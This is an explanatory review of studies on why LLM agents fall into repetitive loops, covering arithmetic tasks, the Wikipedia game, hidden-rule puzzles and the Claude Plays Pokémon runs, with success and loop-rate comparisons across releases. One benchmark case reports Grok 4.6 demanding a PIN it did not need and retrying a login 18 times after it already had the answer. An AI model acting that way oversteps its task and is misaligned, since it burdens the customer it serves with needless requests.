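A history full of errors can hurt a model's performance even when the model doesn't copy any of them exactly. Sinha, Arun and colleagues studied this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a list of 100 common five-letter words, each with a value between −99 and 99. On every turn it gets one of the words, looks up the value, adds it to a running total and reports the result.

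Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, and all but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its attempts. Mistakes accumulate over a long task even at a constant error rate, but here the error rate itself grew. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right value to its previous total, even when that total was wrong, and accuracy by this measure fell as the task went on.

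A model's accuracy could decline over a long task because the history is long or because it contains mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history had no errors, any decline had to come from length. Larger models were more accurate in this condition, and those above 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect. But accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose, even in the largest models. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning.

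With thinking turned on, Qwen3 models were as accurate after a history of only wrong answers as after one with no errors. Larger size did not protect models from the effect of past errors. Neither did prompting the Gemma 3 models, which were not trained to reason this way, to think step by step.

Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons for this. Reinforcement learning may train models to get the task right rather than to continue the text in front of them. Or the thinking models may be protected because they start each turn afresh. Their history contained no thinking from earlier turns, and they did not refer back to their earlier answers. Models without thinking also improved when they could see only the last few turns. If the second reason is the main one, the result may not carry over to most agent work, because an agent halfway through repairing a program has to build on its earlier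 steps, including the bad ones.

Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in a single turn. Even the largest models could not reliably add more than six values at once without it. With reasoning, GPT-5 managed 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120.

To see whether self-conditioning matters outside the laboratory, Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They judged that something similar had happened in roughly 20% of the failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop and 48% on AlfWorld. They acknowledge that deciding which steps count as mistakes in such tasks is subjective.

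A later study suggests that reasoning reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem and told them to check these before writing their own. Most of the open-weight models lost 10 to 20 percentage points on competition mathematics. On 13 hard problems from a 2025 contest, a single wrong draft lowered GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 51.9% to 18.8%, GPT-5's from 87.5% to 81.7% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 94.2% to 90.4%. On some of the other contests, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost no accuracy.

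Even when the prompt stated that the draft was wrong, accuracy stayed well below normal on most tests. In a number puzzle, the new solutions were also closer in structure to the wrong draft than solutions written from scratch were.

Sinha and colleagues' histories contained wrong totals, while Cheng and colleagues' drafts contained wrong arguments, which are probably harder for a model to ignore. An agent's history usually contains both. Still, performance fell far less for the frontier models than for the small ones, so this cause seems to weaken as models become more capable.

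### Feedback that never changes

Accurate feedback can keep an agent stuck. In *Probing an Embodied LLM*, Zenkri and Brock (2026) tested OpenAI's o1 on a lockbox, a mechanical puzzle whose four parts block one another in a way that isn't visible. The model had to work out by trial and error which part was blocking which, and had 20 moves to free the target part. It chose the moves and a robot arm carried them out. After each move, o1 received a colour photograph, a photograph with depth information, or an exact written description of every part's position.

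o1 solved 8 of 10 attempts with each kind of input, but it needed up to 11 moves to get there with plain photographs and up to 15 with exact descriptions. It misjudged the outcome of a move 22 times with the photographs and only 6 times with the descriptions. In other words, it was quicker with the input it misread more often. With ten attempts each, this could be luck.

Zenkri and Brock therefore ran a larger test in simulation, using GPT-4o and only written descriptions. They controlled how often the description stated the opposite of what the last move had done. GPT-4o succeeded in 23.3% of attempts when every description was true and in about 66% when 40% were false. Above 40%, its success rate fell.

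Loops followed the opposite pattern. Zenkri and Brock counted a loop whenever the same sequence of at least three moves occurred twice in an attempt. About 80% of attempts contained a loop when the reports were accurate. That share was about 26% lower at the 40% noise level, and it rose again with more noise.

The proposed explanation is that the model gets nearly the same input after a failed move. If a part won't budge, the description stays the same, so the model makes the same choice again. A false report at least changes the input. This explanation fits the data, but the noise changed both the loops and the success rate, so the experiment can't prove that one caused the other.

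The accurate descriptions contained enough information to solve the task, since a simple strategy modelled on human behaviour succeeded on every attempt with them. When a part doesn't move, that is useful information, because some other part must be blocking it. GPT-4o apparently made so little use of this that random false descriptions helped it more. Zenkri and Brock tested only these two models, both long out of date, and we don't know whether newer ones would still benefit from false descriptions.

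### Narrowing choices

An agent may have few likely alternatives left long before it is visibly stuck in a loop. In *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, Duan, Shieh and colleagues tracked the action entropy of agents that work by typing commands. Action entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next actions. When it is close to zero, one action has nearly all the probability. In runs that ended in a loop, entropy drifted below its normal level tens to hundreds of turns before the first repeat.

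A program can check for this drift by comparing an agent's recent entropy with that of loop-free runs. Duan and colleagues tried two ways to reduce looping, but most of the loops remained with either one. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes the model's choices more random, cut the loop rate from 26.7% to 22.9% for Klear-8B-SFT and from 13.7% to 8.2% for Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B. Summarising the history cut the rates to 24.5% and 9.6%, respectively, and did less harm to the accuracy of strong models.

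These results are surprising because summaries doubled Qwen3-8B's loop rate in Chen and colleagues' study. A constant higher temperature also raised it, from 57.3% to 63.3%. Timing may explain the difference. Duan and colleagues acted when a loop seemed near and the recent history was probably already repetitive, so summarising it removed less useful detail. Chen and colleagues' harness summarised whenever the history grew too long, whether or not the agent still needed the details.

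Loops in a model's written reasoning have warning signs as well. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) reports that the meaning of a model's text began to shift before the words repeated, and that words such as "wait" and "but" became unusually frequent just before the repetition began.

Training may partly cause the narrowing. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) gave models up to 100 steps to explore each of three text environments without a task. They explored poorly, which the paper attributes to training that rewards only completing tasks and so encourages narrow routines. The review in *OdysseyArena* is consistent with this explanation. In 38 of its 47 failed attempts, Gemini 3 Pro Preview settled too early on a mediocre strategy without systematically testing others.

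An agent may also repeat a failed action because it has no good idea of what else could work. According to *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026), loops often reflect a faulty internal model of how the environment behaves. An agent that misreads the screen can get stuck too, because it may not realise that its action failed. Better models should understand their environments better and misread screens less often, but whether they also explore more will depend on what developers reward.

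### Do loops cause failure, or only accompany it?

If loops cause failures, training a model not to loop should make it more successful. Chen and colleagues tested this with DeLoop, a method that builds training data from an agent's own loops. For each looping action, a program finds the first later action in the same run that is a different call and not itself a repeat. In one run, Qwen3-8B was counting clusters of online servers on a grid. It asked for the next unvisited server three times and got the same one each time because it hadn't marked that server as visited. It later marked the server, so the training pair has the repeated request as the action to avoid and marking the server as the action to prefer.

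The training then minimises

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(b)/π₀(b)) − log(π(r)/π₀(r))])

where b is the action that broke the loop, r is the repeated action, and π and π₀ are the probabilities that the trained and the original model give to an action, based on the history just before the repeat. The logistic function σ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and β scales that difference. The loss falls as the model comes to favour b over r more strongly than it used to.

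Nobody has to label the pairs or know whether a run succeeded. Of the 8,000 pairs for Qwen3-8B, 82.6% came from failed runs. Using the model's own errors seems to matter. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) trained models to correct artificial errors and found no significant improvement. Even when a model caught its own error, it often made the same one again.

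With compression on, DeLoop cut Qwen3-8B's loop rate from 57.3% to 6.1% but barely changed the model's success rate. The table lists the five models that Chen and colleagues trained, each on its own loops, in order of success before training. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Loop rate before | Loop rate after | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.7 | 2.0 | 17.8 | 19.4 |
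| Qwen3-8B | 57.3 | 6.1 | 25.1 | 25.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5 | 12.9 | 37.7 | 44.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9 | 12.3 | 45.1 | 52.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.7 | 26.0 | 49.7 | 55.3 |

For the two weakest models, looping seems to be mostly a symptom of being unable to solve the tasks, since they kept failing after they stopped looping. Another result for Qwen3-8B supports this. When Chen and colleagues trained it only on pairs from other environments, its success on CodeGym rose to 31.3% while its loop rate stayed at 55.3%.

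For the other three, loops seem to be part of the cause. Compression had lowered the success rates of Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B by about 9 points each, and DeLoop restored about 7. DeLoop also raised Qwen3-32B's success rate with the full history, from 46.3% to 51.3%. The benefit seems to depend more on ability than size, since Qwen3.5-9B is barely larger than Qwen3-8B but gained 5.6 points. Loops use up steps, which lowers success only if the model could have used those steps well.

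Qwen3-8B's lower loop rate after training overstates what it learned. Chen and colleagues took 250 moments at which the untrained model had looped and compared what the trained and untrained versions did next. The trained model repeated itself in 6.0% of cases, down from 15.6%, but it chose the action that had originally broken the loop no more often than before (19.2% against 20.8%). The main change was that it submitted a final answer in 24.0% of cases, up from 3.6%.

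On the 164 tasks where the trained model answered within four steps on average, it solved 30.1% of runs and averaged 2.7 steps. The untrained model solved the same share but averaged 13.0 steps. The trained model had mainly learned when to quit. That is worthwhile because it saves about ten useless steps, and a person who is out of ideas might also do well to stop. If a new release loops far less than its predecessor, its developers may also have taught it when to quit.

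## Do newer models loop less on the same task?

Few studies have run successive releases of a model on the same task with the same harness. Most of these studies report how often each release succeeded, but only some report how often it looped or got out of a loop.

### Looping in 2023 and 2025

*AgentBench* (2023) tested 27 models on eight tasks, from database queries to household chores in a text simulation, and recorded how each attempt ended. The outcome "Task Limit Exceeded" covers both agents that used up their turns and agents that kept repeating themselves. It accounted for 24.9% of attempts by commercial models and 36.9% by open-weight ones. Because the category combines the two cases, these figures don't show how often agents looped. On lateral-thinking puzzles, where the agent reconstructs a story by asking yes-or-no questions, 82.5% of attempts ended this way, but an agent can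 use up its turns without repeating a question.

Transcripts of one household chore show the kind of looping that was common then. The agent had to put a clean bar of soap on a countertop. GPT-3.5-turbo opened the first cabinet, found a cloth, closed the cabinet and tried to examine the second without walking to it. The simulation replied that the first cabinet was closed, so the model went back to that one. It opened the same cabinet five times and never used the command for going to the second. GPT-4 did use that command and searched the cabinets, the sinks and the toilet, but then wrongly reported that the room had no soap. When the simulation replied that nothing had happened, GPT-4 checked the toilet again and then the countertop, where the soap was. GPT-4 completed 78% of these chores and GPT-3.5-turbo 16%.

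The harness may have caused some of the repetition in *AgentBench*. It dropped the oldest messages once the history passed about 3,500 tokens, and it always took the model's most likely output, which makes exact repeats more likely.

In 2025, Cemri and colleagues published MAST, a classification of 14 ways in which systems of several cooperating agents fail, including step repetition. They based it on more than 1,600 recorded runs of seven such systems, according to Hugging Face's *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail Using IT-Bench and MAST*. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) used MAST to sort the failures of agents that carry out investigations. It gives step repetition a share of 15.7% and reports it as the most common failure across all the models, with 86 instances for GPT-OSS-120B and 36 for Gemini 3 Flash. But Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 71% of its successful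 runs and 59% of its failed ones, so much of this repetition was probably harmless.

These baselines confirm that looping was common, but they can't be used to start a trend line because *AgentBench* counted attempts that ended in a certain way, while MAST labels events within a run.

### Success by release in the Wikipedia game

LLM-WikiRace, the Wikipedia game that Ziomek and colleagues built, is much better suited to comparing releases. It uses a fixed copy of 549,232 Wikipedia pages from June 2025, so later edits can't change the difficulty. On each turn, the model receives the titles of the current and target pages, an ordered list of the pages it has visited, and up to 50 links, but not the article's text. It chooses one link per turn and has 30 clicks to reach the target.

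A game's difficulty depends on the fewest clicks needed to get from one page to the other. There are 200 easy games (3 or 4 clicks), 150 medium ones (5 or 6) and 100 hard ones (7 or 8). The limit of 30 is fairly generous, since Llama-3-70B's success rate stopped rising well before it. The harness also helps by trimming long lists of links to the 50 closest to the target. When it filled most of the list at random instead, Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate on medium games fell from 53% to 33%, while GPT-5 Mini's hardly changed.

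The table gives the percentage of games that each release won, and the average number of tokens it used per step.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Tokens per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 91.0 | 56.7 | 15.2 | 527 |
| Gemini 3 | 95.0 | 66.0 | 23.0 | 1,848 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 96.0 | 69.8 | 29.0 | 1,905 |
| GPT-5 | 92.5 | 60.0 | 15.0 | 1,826 |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.0 | 50.7 | 10.0 | 1,008 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91.5 | 56.0 | 18.0 | 1,906 |
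| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.0 | 56.7 | 16.0 | 1,354 |

Gemini improved at every level with each release, while GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5 and the two Opus models were about equal. But 100 hard games is a small sample. If two releases win shares p₁ and p₂ of n games each, then

standard error of the difference = √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ n]

and a 95% interval reaches 1.96 standard errors to either side of the observed difference. For the hard games, this gives:

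| Comparison | Change in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 to 3 | +7.8 | −3 to +19 |
| Gemini 3 to 3.1 | +6.0 | −6 to +18 |
| Gemini 2.5 to 3.1 | +13.8 | +2 to +25 |
| GPT-5 to 5.2 | −5.0 | −14 to +4 |
| Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −2.0 | −12 to +8 |

Only the change from Gemini 2.5 to 3.1 exceeds sampling error. Neither of the two steps in between does so by itself, and the GPT and Opus changes could easily be luck. (All the models played the same games, so comparing them game by game would probably give somewhat narrower intervals.)

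The GPT result is harder to dismiss when all 450 games are counted. GPT-5 won 290 and GPT-5.2 won 266, a gap that chance would produce only about 3% of the time. The Opus models won 285 and 283. So on this task, the GPT models probably got slightly worse, the Opus models stayed about the same, and the third family clearly improved.

Some of the differences between releases may come from how much the models think before each click rather than how well they think. Gemini 3 used more than three times as many tokens per step as Gemini 2.5, while GPT-5.2 used 45% fewer than GPT-5. More thinking isn't enough to win, though. Kimi K2 used 8,105 tokens per step and won 7% of the hard games, and Gemini 3.1 won more than Gemini 3 with almost the same number of tokens.

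Among small open-weight models, Ministral 8B is newer than Mistral 7B and about the same size, and the difference in looping between them was within sampling error at every level. Much of the far larger drop in looping from Mistral-7B to Ministral-3-14B in *TIDE* may therefore be due to the newer model's size.

### Getting stuck and getting out

A higher success rate could mean that a model loops less often or that it recovers from loops more often. Gemini 3 looped in 13% of easy games under Ziomek and colleagues' revisit rule, but still won 62% of the games in which it looped. On the hard level, it looped in 86% of games and won 10% of those. The model and the rule were the same at both levels, so its ability to recover depends on the difficulty of the game.

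Gemini 3 also won all 14 hard games in which it didn't loop and about 9 in which it did, which matches its 23% success rate. On the easy level, it looped in 26 games and lost 10 of them, which were its only losses. The step limit partly explains why this model almost never lost without looping, because lost games are always the longest.

The paper's main text puts Claude Opus 4.5's success rate in the hard games where it looped at 1%, but the appendix puts it at 12%. The 1% figure can't be right, because Opus 4.5 looped in 92 of the 100 hard games and won 18 overall. At 1%, it would have won about one of those 92 games, for at most 9 wins even if it had won all 8 others. The 12% figure, or about 11 wins, fits the total. At that rate, Opus 4.5 recovered from loops about as often as Gemini 3 did.

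The paper's text doesn't give a loop rate or a recovery rate for Gemini 3.1, but we can use the same arithmetic to work out what might have changed. Gemini 3.1 won 29 hard games, six more than Gemini 3. If it recovered from 10% of its loops, as Gemini 3 did, it must have looped in about 79% of games instead of 86%. If it looped as often as Gemini 3, it must have recovered from about 17% of its loops. We can't tell from the success rates whether it looped less, recovered more, or both. But if Gemini 3.1 also looped whenever it lost, it still looped in at least 71% of the hard games.

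Other models can loop equally often but recover at different rates. On the medium level, Kimi K2 and Llama 3.3 70B both looped in 73% of games, but Kimi K2 recovered in 29% of those games and Llama in 17%. On the hard level, Kimi K2's most-visited page received an average of 6.2 visits per game, so many of its loops involved far more than a single wrong turn.

### Noticing a loop without leaving it

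To find out why models stayed stuck, Ziomek and colleagues read the written reasoning from 18 games by Gemini 3 and 18 by Opus 4.5, half of them lost. Both models usually started sensibly by heading for a broad page with many links, as human players often do. About two-thirds of the games contained a loop. In nearly all of those, the model wrote that it was revisiting a page, but it often didn't then change its strategy.

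In one hard game, the target was Rojhuwas, a village in India. Gemini 3 reached the right district, then spent most of its remaining clicks going back and forth between two nearby towns, Rewari and Bawal. At step 14, it wrote that it would reassess its approach, but then chose Bawal again. In the same game, Opus 4.5 got stuck on a page whose only two links led back to the page itself and to the article on berries. It chose the link to the same page three times, noting by the third that this looked like a loop, and then chose the article on berries. It had few good options by then, so it probably made its mistake earlier.

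Gemini 3 did escape a loop in another game, though slowly. The target was a family of art collectors in Britain. At step 9, on the page for the Parthenon, the model chose Athens as a route to the British Museum. At step 15 it was back on the Parthenon page and chose Athens again for the same reason. At step 26 it identified the loop, chose Ephesus instead, and reached the target in time.

The models had a complete list of the pages they had visited, so missing records can't explain these loops as they did many of Qwen3-8B's. But the prompt didn't include the models' earlier reasoning or the links they had seen on other pages. At step 15, Gemini 3 could see that it had gone from the Parthenon to Athens before, but not why, or what it had found there. A harness that kept this information might have helped it notice the problem sooner.

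Both models usually noticed when an approach wasn't working, but they were much worse at the next two steps in our working definition of common sense, drawing the right inference and changing course.

Some loops also came from factual errors. In one game, Opus 4.5 placed the village of Sječevac in Serbia instead of Croatia. It clicked through Serbian towns for a dozen steps, reached the page for Croatia at step 15, and then went back to Serbia. Gemini 3 placed the village in the right country and won the same game in five clicks. A sensible person might have questioned the assumption after so many failed attempts. Opus 4.5 never did, but a model with better knowledge wouldn't have needed to.

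Ziomek and colleagues tested models' knowledge separately from the game by asking whether one page links to another. Among models without reasoning training, the answers predicted success in the game fairly well. Reasoning models did up to 20 percentage points better than their knowledge would suggest. A new release can therefore win more games because it knows more or plans better, even if it is no better at escaping loops.

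Reinforcement learning on the game itself raised a small Qwen model's success rate from 22.5% to 67.5% on easy games and from 1.3% to 4.6% on medium ones, but its success on hard games stayed at zero. The training rewarded single clicks that led towards the target, so the model got no direct practice at recovering from a bad position over several moves.

### How people compare

Ziomek and colleagues compared Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 with the published results of a daily online version of the game. All three models won every game. The human players won 98.5% of theirs and took, on average, at least one more unnecessary step than the models. People saw every link on a page, while the models saw at most 50, which may have made the game easier for the models. More importantly, these games were easier than even the easy level of LLM-WikiRace. Nobody in this comparison played the hard games,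 so we don't know whether people would also loop on those.

*Can Language Models Play the Wikipedia Game?* (Hickey, Knight and Bishop, 2026), a later study, found that people were more efficient than models. Nine people played 109 games between randomly chosen pages, with ten minutes for each. The best models, which included GPT-4o and o3-mini, won about as often as people did but needed more steps. These models are much older than the ones Ziomek and colleagues compared with people, which may explain the different result. The study doesn't measure looping, because the harness stopped models from returning to pages they had already visited. It does suggest that preventing revisits wasn't enough to make these models as efficient as people.

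### Why the same models hardly loop in *TIDE*

Frontier models had loop ratios close to zero in *TIDE*, but they looped in most of the hard Wikipedia games. Ziomek and colleagues report loop rates above 80% for nearly all models in those games. DeepSeek-R1, which hardly ever looped in *TIDE*, lost 83% of them.

Much of this difference comes from how a loop is defined. The revisit rule counts a single return to a broad page to try a different link as a loop, but *TIDE* does not. Such a return is often sensible in the Wikipedia game, because the agent can only see a page by visiting it.

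Difficulty also affects how often models loop. In the Wikipedia results, which use one definition of a loop throughout, Gemini 3's loop rate was more than six times as high on the hard level as on the easy one. *TIDE*'s tasks were mostly within reach of the best models, so those models had fewer chances to get stuck. Some of the Wikipedia loops would also count under *TIDE*'s strict definition, which requires the same cycle to repeat immediately. Gemini 3 did this when it kept alternating between Rewari and Bawal.

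A near-zero loop ratio on an easy task therefore can't show that a model has stopped looping.

### Finding hidden rules

*OdysseyArena* defines a loop strictly and sets difficult tasks in which the agent has to discover how an environment works by trial and error. In one environment, the agent must turn on a set of lights, but each light responds only when certain others are on or off, and the agent isn't told these conditions. If a condition isn't met, the agent gets a generic failure message and nothing changes. Trying the same light again straight away is certain to fail, so an immediate repeat is always a mistake.

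In the other environments, the agent repairs a software project whose packages depend on particular versions of one another, runs a power grid with hidden weather cycles, or trades shares whose prices follow hidden factors. Each environment had 30 tasks, and every model attempted each task four times. The table shows the average profit for trading and average success rates for the rest.

| Environment | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | People |
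|---|---|---|---|
| Lights | 29.2% | 44.2% | 81.7% |
| Software packages | 50.0% | 65.8% | 77.5% |
| Power grid | 10.8% | 30.0% | 25.0% |
| Trading (profit) | 33.0% | 67.7% | 92.6% |

The newer release did better in all four. It closed a little over a quarter of the gap to people on the lights and more than half on the software packages. On the power grid its average was higher than people's, but people solved 60% of the tasks at least once, compared with 37% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. This is better evidence of a narrowing gap than the Wikipedia game, because people did the same tasks as the models and the tasks were hard for both.

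But the gain in success doesn't show that repetition became rarer. The manual review that found repeated invalid actions in 13 of 47 failed attempts covers only Gemini 3 Pro Preview, so there is no earlier count to compare it with. In only two of the 47 did the review find that the model was unable to plan. Ziomek and colleagues found something similar in the Wikipedia game, where models made reasonable plans but struggled to replace them.

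Both Gemini models solved every lights task when the prompt stated the hidden rules. They could apply the rules but couldn't reliably discover them. In the transcripts, Gemini 3 Pro Preview sometimes drew a conclusion too early. For example, a light might respond only when a second light was on and a third was off. If it responded just after the model switched on the second light, the model could conclude that only the second light mattered. An agent with a wrong rule like this will keep making moves that should work under that rule but fail.

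Longer tasks brought back much of the difficulty. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's success rate fell from 65.8% to 10.0% in a version of the software environment with tasks that often exceed 1,000 steps.

### The wider literature and newer models

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, July 2026) reviewed 27 papers on agent failures. It found the most convincing progress on short, well-specified tasks, such as choosing the right tool for a single request, brief website navigation and fixing narrowly defined bugs. On WebArena, a set of website tasks, the best reported success rate rose from about 14% to 61.7% in around 18 months, although the 61.7% came from a harness built for such work. People succeed on about 78% of the tasks.

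Albayaydh and colleagues found less progress on long tasks. In one study they cover, web agents succeeded 40–50% of the time on short tasks but less than 10% of the time when the same tasks came after a long history, mainly because they lost track of the goal and got stuck in repetitive loops. In another, programming agents reread files and repeated failed tool calls more often as the conversation grew. Albayaydh and colleagues also describe a "no-recovery bottleneck", in which an agent that makes an early mistake can rarely detect and undo it. Yet they cite an analysis by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which attributes much of the growth in the length of tasks agents can complete to better reliability and error recovery.

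These two findings can both be true if newer models recover from mistakes that earlier models couldn't, but get stuck on harder ones, as Gemini 3's results on the easy and hard Wikipedia games suggest. The review can't settle this because it summarises studies of different models and tasks and doesn't track the loop rate from one release to the next. Many of its sources are also from 2025 or earlier.

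The comparisons in LLM-WikiRace and *OdysseyArena* don't include any model released since mid-2026, but individual cases show that looping hasn't disappeared. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents in business software, Grok 4.6 had to look up an order's status, which required one tool call. It asked the customer for a PIN it didn't need, and the program playing the customer made one up, which caused the original problem. Grok 4.6 then tried to log in with that PIN 18 times and got the same rejection each time. During the run it looked up the order and learned that it had been delivered, but instead of using that answer, it kept asking for the login details until the ten-minute limit ended the run. This is a single chosen case, so it can't show how often Grok 4.6 loops this way.

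*T1* (2026) gives a more hopeful example, comparing the same model on one task before and after reinforcement learning. The task was to build an old graphics program whose usual download site no longer had the files. Before the training, the model kept trying that site, and the error pages repeatedly filled its context window. Its final report correctly identified the problem and named the solution, but the model hadn't acted on it. After the training, the model made the same diagnosis, switched to another site and finished in 65 turns. It also had a larger context window and a higher turn limit, though it finished within the original limit of 100 turns. This is only one task, but the trained model acted on its diagnosis, which is the kind of change that was missing in the Wikipedia game.

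## What did successive Claude models show by playing Pokémon Red?

The longest comparison of successive releases on one task is Claude Plays Pokémon, a livestream in which Anthropic's models play in turn *Pokémon Red*, a Game Boy game from the 1990s. The player explores a region, trains a team of creatures, wins eight badges by defeating gym leaders, and then crosses a cave called Victory Road to face the last opponents. Many of the caves and buildings along the way are mazes or puzzles, so there are many places to get stuck.

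David Hershey of Anthropic started the project around June 2024 to see how Claude handles very long tasks, according to Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* (April 2025). He returned to it with each major release, and the public stream began in February 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. He described the model as playing "entirely on its own" (BGR, 2025). His colleague Dianne Na Penn told The Information that standard tests miss part of a model's quality, much as an SAT score doesn't show how smart someone is.

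Pokémon Red suits our question because the game stays the same across model releases, and anyone watching can see which landmarks a model reaches. A person needs roughly 25 hours to finish it, which for an agent means thousands of interdependent decisions.

Hershey also kept the harness fairly simple on purpose. At each step, the model gets a screenshot. Because Claude has trouble with pixel art, the harness also reads the model's location, the squares it can walk on and the condition of its team from the game's memory. The model can press buttons or use a pathfinding tool, and it keeps notes in files because the game is far too long for its context window. The game pauses while the model thinks. In the early runs, a second copy of Claude reviewed the player's actions and tried to keep it from going in circles.

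### From Mt. Moon to Victory Road

Claude 3.7 Sonnet spent 78 hours of one run in Mt. Moon, an early cave with only a few levels, and 69 hours there in the next. The first of these runs ended because the model didn't realise it had to talk to a character named Bill. It kept walking the same circuit of buildings and sometimes suggested the game was broken.

On the next run, the model deliberately let all its creatures faint in Mt. Moon, which sends the player back to a healing centre. Engadget calls this one of the model's more novel solutions, but it put the model back outside the entrance. Common sense requires judging whether a new approach could work, as well as being willing to try one. The model then wrongly concluded that it had got through the cave and deleted its notes on the cave. It finally reached the next city after the second copy of Claude pointed out that it was in a loop.

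Even so, Hershey saw progress. Claude 3.7 could spend hours acting on a bad guess, but he said earlier models "would kind of go on doing that forever".

The next four releases (Sonnet 4, Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5) got no further in the story than Claude 3.7, so the furthest point reached did not change for most of 2025. They all stopped at the same two obstacles, a maze called the Team Rocket Hideout and the gym of a leader named Erika, but they got there faster.

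Opus 4.5 got past both obstacles, but with difficulty. It spent about four days, or 8,000 steps, circling Erika's gym in search of a way through. It needed to cut down a small tree that was in plain view. It identified cutting as relevant but tried to cut through the roof. Eventually it left to do the Hideout, came back more than 13,000 steps later, and found the tree almost at once.

*A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon* (2026), written by a friend of Julian Bradshaw and edited by Bradshaw, is the fullest account of the later runs. It reports that Opus 4.5 got through Mt. Moon in about 1,000 steps. Claude 3.7 spent 78 hours there at roughly 250 steps an hour, or nearly 20,000 steps.

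Opus 4.5 then got stuck in Silph Co., a large office building where the player needs a Card Key that lies on the ground in an out-of-the-way spot. The model treated objects on the ground as worthless, and when it noticed the key at all, it often mistook it for an unimportant character. It kept searching the building's floors for weeks until it picked up the key for no apparent reason. It took just over 50,000 steps to get through the building, compared with 29,000 for the whole game up to that point.

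The next area, which viewers had feared, took only 8,000 steps because the model searched methodically and kept good notes. But it spent 112,000 steps in Cinnabar Mansion, where it couldn't work out which switches moved which barriers and kept writing wrong conclusions into its notes. It reached Victory Road after about 200,000 steps in total and got stuck again. Two weeks later Anthropic released Opus 4.6, and the game started over.

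Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road in about 30,000 steps and then stayed there for months. Opus 4.7 finished the game in May 2026. After narrowly losing the final battle, it sensibly bought healing items before trying again. Bradshaw and his friend think Opus 4.7 won because small improvements had added up, not because it was a big leap over the two releases before it.

### Why the boulder switches took so long

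Victory Road stopped two Claude releases but not the third. Its puzzles require the player to push a boulder onto a floor switch. To solve one, an agent has to see the switch, remember what switches look like, and infer that the boulder belongs there.

Bradshaw and his friend mostly blame the models' poor vision. They report that neither Opus 4.5 nor Opus 4.6 could see the switches. Opus 4.6 solved the first puzzle by pushing the boulder onto every square it could reach. The later puzzles had more squares to try, and the model began to doubt that there was a switch.

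A viewer who replied to their post remembered it differently, saying that Opus 4.6 did notice that one tile looked different and sometimes wrote that it might be a switch, but more often took it for an item or decoration. By the viewer's account, it occasionally thought of finding the right tile before moving the boulder, but soon got distracted and went back to trying random positions or walking into walls to check for hidden doors. A note it had once written about what a switch looked like helped with the next puzzles, until it deleted the note while tidying its files.

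If this viewer is right, poor vision was only part of the problem. Deleting the note was a failure of memory, and a person wouldn't have needed the note. Dismissing the tile showed poor judgement, because anyone looking for a place to put a boulder should first try the one square that looks different. Poor vision also made the Card Key look like a character, but a sensible player who had searched every floor several times would have gone to check.

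Opus 4.7 is a partial test of the two accounts. It saw the switches clearly and got through, which suggests that vision had been the main obstacle, although the model had also improved in other ways. But on one puzzle it took nearly a day to realise that it should keep pushing the boulder left. Its notes and saved screenshots both showed a switch on that side, so neither vision nor memory explains the delay.

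### Noticing failure and leaving too soon

Hershey said that Claude 3.7 noticed failure sooner than its predecessors, and viewers later said the same of Opus 4.5. Bradshaw and his friend think Opus 4.7, and probably Opus 4.6, was better still, but they call the improvement "very difficult to quantify" and give no count of loops or escapes for any run.

Such impressions can also conflict. Bradshaw and his friend found Opus 4.7 a bit more stubborn than Opus 4.6, while a viewer who replied to them thought it gave up too readily. When Opus 4.7 had trouble in a dark cave called Rock Tunnel, it left to fetch an ability that lights the cave. A human player would find this useful, but the harness already showed the model where it could walk. The same viewer saw it switch back and forth between several dungeons that it could have solved one at a time, which added a lot of travelling.

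Leaving isn't always a mistake. In Silph Co., Opus 4.7 mistook a locked door for a conveyor belt and couldn't work out how to use the Card Key. It went off to do something else and solved the problem when it came back, much as Opus 4.5 had done with Erika's tree. But if a puzzle contains everything the player needs, leaving it usually just wastes time. An agent therefore has to judge why it is stuck, which is harder than noticing that it is. (GPT-5.2 made a similar mistake with the motherboards, when it gave up on a count that it could have finished.)

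The models' note-taking is easier to compare than their judgement. qingze's blog post *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* describes Anthropic's comparison of two models at 14,000 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was stuck in the second town and had 31 files of notes, including two near-duplicates about caterpillar creatures. Opus 4.6 had three badges and 10 well-organised files, including one with lessons from its failures.

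### How much of the progress came from the harness?

Opus 4.7 used a slightly different harness from Opus 4.6. Hershey had added tools for zooming in on part of the screen and for saving screenshots, and the model could now press more buttons in a single step. This makes the step counts hard to compare. One viewer suspected that Opus 4.7 needed more button presses than Opus 4.6 to make the same progress.

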